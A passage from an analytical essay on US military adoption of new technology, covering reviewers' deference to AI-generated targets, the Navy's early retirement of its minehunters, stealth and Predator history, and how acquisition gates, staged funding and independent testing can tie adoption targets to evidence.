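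A randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that this difference in effort matters. The 2,784 participants labeled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI.

The evidence on time pressure itself is mixed. In the tumor cell experiment, experts gave up correct judgments about 7 percent of the time with or without time pressure, but those under time pressure ended up with estimates further from the truth in those cases. Time pressure may therefore make the errors that reviewers miss worse without making them more frequent. This is only suggestive, because *Stuck on Suggestions* bases the difference in estimates on few cases and reports no statistical test of it.

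A shortage of time would matter most in military targeting. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the command used them to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

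A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each target depends on how many people were checking at once. With 20 people, each target could have had about 29 minutes, and with 100 it could have had more than two hours. The pace is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the checks unless Central Command also reveals how many people made them and how often they rejected a target.

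Some checks remained. GAO describes Maven as picking out possible targets for people to assess, so human review was part of the design. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum on national security made "assurance", which includes reliability and control, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it, while requiring the military to deploy new models within a month.

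Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer to a model that presents precise coordinates and a ranked list in fluent prose. They also argue that if nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. Both could happen. A new analyst might accept everything, while one who has seen a bad target might reject good ones, and neither would know when to trust the model. Parasuraman and Riley likewise expected both misuse and disuse when managers impose automation carelessly. Still, the war itself was an obvious cause of the pace in Iran, and there is no evidence that an adoption target set it.

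### How the Navy gave up its minehunters

The US Navy's replacement of its minehunting ships is the best-documented case of an institution retiring old equipment before testers had shown that the new equipment worked. The old Avenger-class ships have wooden hulls covered in fiberglass, and their crews sail into or close to minefields to find mines with sonar. The replacement is the littoral combat ship, an aluminum warship for coastal waters. It stays outside the minefield and sends in helicopters and unmanned boats, which make up its "mine countermeasures mission package".

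The Navy had good reasons for the change. The four Avengers based in Bahrain had each served for more than 30 years, and an unmanned boat can hit a mine without killing anyone.

Its first attempt, the Remote Minehunting System, began in 1993. An unmanned, partly submerged vehicle towed a sonar and recorded what it found. The system had to average 75 hours between failures serious enough to stop a mission, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E.

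| Measurement | Average hours between mission failures |
|---|---|
| Requirement for the vehicle | 75 |
| Navy's figure for the vehicle, 2013 tests | 192.5 |
| DOT&E's figure from the same tests | 31.3 |
| Vehicle in shipboard trials, 2015 | 17.7 |
| Whole system in shipboard trials, 2015 | 15.6 |

The Navy got its much higher figure partly by counting hours when the vehicle was out of the water and analysts were studying its recordings. DOT&E explained that the Navy had also left out several critical failures. At 17.7 hours between failures, the vehicle had about a one in four chance of running for a full day without one, compared with nearly three in four at the required 75 hours.

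In the 2015 trials, a ship with four of these vehicles averaged five hours of minehunting a week. Six times, a support boat had to tow a broken vehicle to port. The Navy cancelled the program in early 2016, after concluding that tests run from shore had given it "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity, according to DOT&E. The trials had exposed the problems while the Avengers were still in service.

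The next system, the Unmanned Influence Sweep System, is a boat that tows a magnetic cable and a noise generator to set off mines. In June 2022 the test office reported that it was not operationally suitable, because it was available only 29 percent of the time when operating from a littoral combat ship. The Navy declared it operational the following month. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* warned that the system would be the Navy's only means of sweeping mines at sea once the Avengers were retired.

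If three ships each carried one of these systems and the systems broke down independently, all three would be out of action about 36 percent of the time. The Navy may have improved the system since those tests, but it ran no operational tests of the minehunting package in fiscal years 2024 or 2025.

The standard had also become easier to meet. GAO found that by 2021 the Navy had changed the package's requirements to focus on whether its parts worked with the ship instead of how fast they cleared mines, Fabey reports in *LCS countermine and anti-submarine mission packages still face hurdles, GAO reports*. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Navy make its decision to use littoral combat ships depend on progress in fixing their faults.

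In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that the new ships, together with the Navy's other remaining minehunting forces, met the requirements for the Middle East and that the Avengers there could retire. The test office could not determine whether the package was effective. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reports that the Navy fielded the package's helicopter systems in 2016 without a full operational test and told the office it did not intend to do the missing evaluations. On September 25 the Navy held a ceremony in Bahrain for the last of the four Avengers (U.S. Navy, 2025).

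The Navy needed minehunters within six months. By March 11, 2026, Iran was reportedly laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. The four retired ships were on their way to Philadelphia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Four U.S. minesweeping ships long helped root out mines in Middle East* (2026). Military Times reported that later that month one of their three replacements was in the Indian Ocean and the other two were in Singapore. In April, TWZ reported, observers saw two of the Navy's last four Avengers, which are based in Japan, heading west from Singapore.

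Officers disagreed about the new package. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, called it "a very, very good package" when fully working, according to Navy Times (2026). Mike Sparks, a retired captain who once commanded one of the Bahrain minesweepers, told Military Times that he had come round to it after early doubts. Other retired captains thought the automation still could not match a crewed ship. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, noted that a fault in the lift, crane or boat's tow hook could stop the whole package, and that the crew would probably need the manufacturer to repair it.

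On August 28 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, announced that American forces had cleared the shipping routes through the Strait of Hormuz. Navy divers and SEALs led the work, with help from aircraft, according to *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026). Unmanned boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar, and some robotic craft could also destroy mines, according to *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026). The unmanned systems were useful there alongside people who could take over the most difficult step.

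The Navy relied on the new package prematurely in the Middle East, because it retired the crewed ships without the evidence its own testers had asked for. It still had some fallbacks, since the Secretary's certification explicitly counted on other forces such as the divers. Keeping the Avengers in Bahrain might not have cleared the strait sooner, because Iranian missiles would have threatened them in port. TWZ considered moving the new ships out of the Gulf a prudent precaution, though it questioned why they went so far. The same outcome could have occurred without an adoption target, because the age of the old ships already gave the Navy a reason to replace them.

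The Navy is planning a separate certification for the Pacific, where it bases its last four Avengers. If the Secretary signs it and those ships retire too, the Navy will have no crewed minehunters left.

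## How a target can be tied to evidence

The Navy retired its minehunters too soon, but waiting too long to adopt new systems also leaves people with poor equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that every month of delay in a weapon program means troops rely on older, less capable machines for longer.

The best case for forcing adoption is that a target might break a deadlock. People who have built careers around flying a plane or commanding a tank have reasons to doubt a machine that could replace them, and they may demand proof that they would never ask of a crewed vehicle. Some systems also improve only in use, because testers can't foresee everything that soldiers, weather and enemies will do to them. A service may therefore refuse to buy a machine until someone proves that it works, even though proving it requires buying some.

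### What pressure did for stealth and the Predator

Warner's example of resistance was the Air Force's early opposition to stealth aircraft. DARPA had Lockheed and Northrop build models that couldn't fly, then compared the models on a radar range. Lockheed won and built two small demonstrator aircraft in a program called Have Blue.

Some of the doubters worked for Lockheed, including Kelly Johnson, its most celebrated designer, who said of the odd-looking plane "That'll never fly", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. The plane flew in 1977, and the test results led the Air Force to develop a stealth fighter. Lockheed got the development contract in November 1978, and the resulting F-117 became operational in October 1983, according to DARPA's *Tacit Blue*.

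Outside pressure mattered in the development of stealth. According to an account on the website Pioneers of Stealth, William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, saw the value of stealth better than most Air Force officers did and told the Air Force to start full-scale development. But some Air Force officers had brought him the idea, so the service was divided.

When the Air Force committed to the F-117, it had radar measurements and about a year of flights. This evidence showed that stealth worked but not that the aircraft was reliable, and both demonstrators eventually crashed. The 1978 contract was for development, so the Air Force still had years to find faults before it depended on the fighter. DARPA and Perry forced the service to look at the evidence without needing a target for how much of the fleet should be stealthy.

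The Predator's history is more disputed. Many pilots disdained drones, according to the National Security Archive, but General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, fought the Army and Navy for control of the Predator because he feared a gap in reconnaissance. The Predator flew reconnaissance missions in the Balkans before the Air Force armed it. Whittle (2011) traces the work of arming it from spring 1999 to October 2001.

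Whittle credits the Air Force alone, and chiefly General John Jumper, with arming the drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The same magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* describes a history by Thomas Ehrhard, who found that the Air Force had long supported drones. Both studies came from a think tank that belongs to the Air Force's own association, and Ehrhard was an assistant to the service's chief of staff. By contrast, an article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, blames Air Force culture for neglecting drones and says Congress had to force the service to let enlisted personnel fly them.

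Both accounts could be right, because a few generals can champion a machine that most of their colleagues dislike. A speaker in a Hoover Institution recording says the Predator was a niche project until the attacks of September 11, 2001 ended resistance to arming it. By then it had flown unarmed in two wars, so commanders knew much more about the airframe than about the missile.

These two cases make pressure look better than it is, because people remember the machines that succeeded. The Army spent 14 years and $1.2 billion on the Aquila drone, which never flew properly, and Congress cancelled it in 1988. An outsider who forced the Army to field it would have done harm. Flight tests distinguished Aquila from the Predator, which nobody could have done by asking which one the services resisted.

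### A maturity gate in law

Congress can require evidence before a program moves forward, as it did for the Joint Strike Fighter in 2000. In January 2006 it extended this kind of requirement to major programs generally. The law now governs Milestone B, the approval to begin engineering and manufacturing development. A senior official had to certify, among other things, that the technology had worked in a relevant environment, roughly TRL 6. Most of the critical technologies in Future Combat Systems fell short of that standard in 2003, so under this law an official would have had to refuse approval or sign a waiver.

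Congress loosened the certification requirement in December 2024. It changed the provision's title from "certification required" to "factors to be considered", according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs*. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) reports that Congress described the aim as "streamlining".

The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, still lists a demonstration in a relevant environment. The official must confirm having considered it and send Congress a written record within 15 days of approval. On a loose reading, the official could consider a failed demonstration and approve the program anyway. Congress also removed the waiver. Programs with a waiver had to disclose in their budget documents that they had not met the requirements, so removing it did not necessarily make the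 law stricter.

Programs can also avoid the gate by using the rapid pathway, which it doesn't cover. The same 2024 law made that pathway permanent, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*.

A gate also has to come before the commitment it is supposed to control. In 2024 Congress barred that year's money for building a new frigate until the Navy had approved 95 percent of its basic and functional design drawings, according to LegiList's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. The test was clear and measurable, but the Navy had already ordered six ships, under options worth over $3.4 billion. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

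### Releasing money on test results

Congress can fund a target in stages, with each new stage depending on the results of the last. Suppose the Army wants 500 self-driving supply trucks. Congress first pays for five prototypes. If they pass a test that Congress specified in advance, it releases money for 30 more, which soldiers use for six months. Congress funds the other 465 only if those 30 also meet the reliability requirement.

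GAO found that leading companies do something similar. They review the case for each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design. The Pentagon's budget process instead encourages programs to commit their money quickly, because they may otherwise lose it to other programs.

The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how expensive it can be to buy in bulk before a small trial. The Army bought nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. A trial with 200 headsets might have revealed many of the shortcomings. But suppliers need steady orders, and a factory that waits six months for a test result may lose its workers. Congress can reduce this problem by paying for a small, continuous production run, though some rework would be needed.

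### Starting with what works

To follow GAO's July 2026 advice to develop immature technology separately, the Army could start with supply convoys in which four trucks follow a vehicle driven by a human. A separate project, with its own budget and no delivery date, would develop software for driving without a lead vehicle. When the software passed its tests, the Army would add it to the trucks.

The Pentagon accepted that advice, but by June 2026 it had carried out almost none of the similar recommendations about product development that GAO made in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its November 2025 acquisition strategy calls for plans to mature technology on the rapid pathway. The strategy also suggests that readiness assessments for rapid prototypes could cover only integration, which might let an immature component through.

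The truck that follows a leader would be a minimum viable product. GAO found that only 16 of the 48 programs it examined had built or planned one that fully met its standard. Of 23 programs on the rapid pathway, 14 had no plans for one. The program for the B-52's new engines had a good reason not to work this way. Its officials said that a bomber needs all its flight-critical systems from the start. The method suits a truck or a software tool better, because the first version can do one job well and leave the others to people.

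### A tester with power to delay

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the operational test plans of major programs, and so can block a poor test. But a service can still field a system after a bad result. The Navy declared its minesweeping boat operational a month after the Director's office had found it unsuitable. A stronger rule would release production money only after a favorable finding from the Director, and would let the Defense Secretary overrule an unfavorable one only in a public letter.

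Testers can also prevent delays if programs involve them early. In December 2025 GAO reported that nearly half of the programs it examined had not consulted testers when writing their acquisition strategies. It made 13 recommendations, including involving testers early and repeating tests as a design changes. The Pentagon accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the last, which called for formal agreements with users about feedback during tests.

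The department complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that problems found late in development were part of the cause. The two seem closer to each other on this point than either is to the Pentagon's policy. In a November 2025 memorandum, Hegseth told the department to modernize its test facilities, which would help, but also to reduce test oversight.

### Counting missions and keeping a fallback

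A target can count completed missions instead of machines. If 100 trucks each attempt 20 missions a month, they complete 1,900 when they are 95 percent reliable and 1,000 when they are 50 percent reliable, though a count of trucks would be 100 in both cases. But the Army could also reach 1,900 by buying 190 of the 50 percent reliable trucks, so the target has to include the share of attempts that succeed.

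The Air Force had a similar target of 65 combat air patrols for the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, where each patrol meant one place it could watch around the clock. In 2013 General Mike Hostage, who led the service's combat forces, wanted to drop the target. He said the drones were "useless" against an enemy with good air defenses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 Caps* (2013). Counting missions had kept attention on work the drones could do, but the work that mattered had changed. Any target like this needs a set date for reconsidering it.

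To prevent premature reliance, the institution also has to keep its fallback until the new system reaches a stated reliability when its users operate it. The Army could retire half its crewed trucks after the new ones reached 90 percent reliability and the rest after they reached 99 percent. Drivers would need regular practice in the meantime so that they could still drive the crewed trucks in convoy.

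The Space Force benefited from such a fallback in April 2026, when it cancelled OCX, its new control system for GPS. GPS kept working because the Space Force still had the old ground system and could upgrade it, although the satellites can't fully use some of their newest features. But keeping old equipment is expensive. The Air Force has had to spend heavily on its aging tanker aircraft because their replacement is late, and GAO points out that this leaves less money to fix the replacement.

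### Do gates improve results?

GAO (2019) studied 17 programs and found significantly lower cost and schedule growth in those that had completed at least one of three practices. One was to show, before development began, that all critical technologies worked in nearly their final form, according to HSToday. Another was an early design review, which GAO had linked to 36 percent less cost growth and 31 percent less schedule growth, according to Defense One (2022).

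The samples are small, and GAO called an earlier version with 15 programs exploratory. Cautious managers may also choose easier projects, which would have gone better even without a gate. GAO has promoted these practices for decades, so an outside check is valuable.

In *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs*, Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) studied 19 programs from GAO's annual reports and found that those with more mature technology at the start of development tended to have more cost growth rather than less. One satellite program began with all 14 of its critical technologies mature, but its cost more than doubled because of trouble with integration and testing.

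This result is less damaging than it looks, because it uses each program's total cost, which falls when a service buys fewer units. The Navy's DD(X) destroyer had only one mature technology out of 12 in 2006. Its total cost fell from $37.8 billion to $23.6 billion as the Navy cut the order from 32 ships to three, but the cost per ship, including development, rose from about $1.2 billion to $7.9 billion. Satellites also distort the comparison, since they tend to start with mature technology and are unusually hard to test. The same study found that immature technology was a major reason for early overruns and that testing problems mattered more later.

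The evidence therefore supports gates moderately well, provided that they continue after development starts. But almost all of that evidence concerns cost and schedule. None of these studies measured how often the finished weapons failed in the field, which matters most for premature reliance.

### Gaming, poor tests and the cost of waiting

Managers can pass a gate by changing what it requires. After the cost of the B-52's new radar rose sharply, the Air Force dropped five of 25 planned capabilities and called the rest a minimum viable product. GAO rejected the label because the service had cut features to save money after years of work instead of starting with the essential ones. Program officials replied that the radar already contains the missing capabilities and that a later upgrade could use them. The cut may have been sensible, but the label made it look like part of a planned development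 method.

Congress can make a requirement harder to change by writing it into the target and having the tester report any change. Someone outside the program should also rate its maturity, because the ratings in Future Combat Systems jumped once the program's own managers took over the rating.

Repeated attempts are a less obvious loophole. If a bad vehicle has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The tester should publish every attempt and allow another only after a real change to the design.

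A gate is also only as reliable as its test, and no rule fully solves this problem. Soldiers can operate the system instead of the developer's engineers, and testers can choose the routes on the morning of the trial and turn on jammers, but they still can't reproduce an enemy who is trying to win. The best remedy is probably to keep recording failures after fielding and to reopen the decision if the records warrant it.

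The cost of waiting deserves a direct comparison. Suppose testing takes d more months, and a working system would be worth V to its users in each of them. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious fault, and L the loss from fielding it with that fault. Waiting costs (1 − p) × V × d on average, and fielding now costs p × L. If the test would find the fault, waiting is better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × V × d

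If a serious fault would cause a $100 million loss, the system would bring $5 million a month in benefits, and testing would take six months, waiting is better when the chance of such a fault is above about 23 percent. An army should therefore field a proven truck quickly but wait for software that is still at TRL 4. For the mine-resistant trucks that Gates rushed to Iraq, the monthly benefit was very large because soldiers were dying every month, and the chance of a serious fault was fairly low because the technology was mature.

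The formula also shows why a fallback helps people who want to field a system quickly. If the old trucks are still running, a fault in the new ones does less damage, so L is smaller and the Army can justify fielding them earlier. The same reasoning allows a much lower threshold for expendable drones.

### The one-third goal, rewritten

Congress could have asked for this kind of evidence in 2000. In April of that year, GAO told it that the Pentagon's buying process had built-in incentives to start programs too early and exaggerate what weapons could do, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2000). A version of the ground vehicle goal that took the warning seriously might read as follows:

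By 2015, unmanned vehicles should complete one third of the dangerous ground missions in a standard brigade exercise. A mission counts only if the vehicle has first shown 90 percent reliability, with 95 percent confidence, on that type of mission in those conditions.

| Part of the goal | Version of 2000 | Version tied to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of combat vehicles | Share of dangerous missions completed with nobody aboard |
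| Threshold | None | At most one failure in 46 trials |
| Tester | None | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with soldiers as operators |
| Review | One report in January 2001 | First trials by 2006, then a review every two years |
| Consequence | None | No production money for a vehicle that fails; development money moves to DARPA if the Army brings nothing to test |

Suppose the exercise has 300 dangerous missions, and the Director fixes the list in advance so that the Army can't raise its score by dropping crewed missions. A supply robot passes its trials in dry weather but fails them in mud. It therefore qualifies only for the 100 dry-weather supply runs and completes 94 of them, which gives the Army a score of 31 percent. To reach one third, the Army has to solve the mud problem or qualify a robot for another job. A vehicle with a true reliability of 99 percent would pass the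 trials about 92 percent of the time, while one with a true reliability of 90 percent would pass about 5 percent of the time.

The heaviest penalty is for refusing to test. A failed test only delays production, and the engineers keep working on the fault. If the Army lost its development money whenever a robot failed, its managers would have a strong reason to arrange an easy trial.

This version would have given the Pentagon failure rates for its robots by 2009, as well as demonstrators. The Army could have met part of the goal with remote control, which would have served Warner's aim of saving lives, but it would have had to show that the radio link survived jamming. Vehicles from outside Future Combat Systems would also have counted, so the goal would have remained in place after the program ended. The small robots that troops were already using against roadside bombs in Iraq could have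 counted too.

The threshold would not have saved Future Combat Systems, because it would not have changed the Army's own 2010 date or covered the network and the crewed vehicles. Only a gate on the whole program could have stopped its approval in 2003. Better wording would not have solved the problem of machine perception either, so the Army would probably still have missed the one-third target in 2015. A later Congress could also have repealed the threshold or exempted the robots, as easily as Congress loosened the Milestone B gate in 2024.
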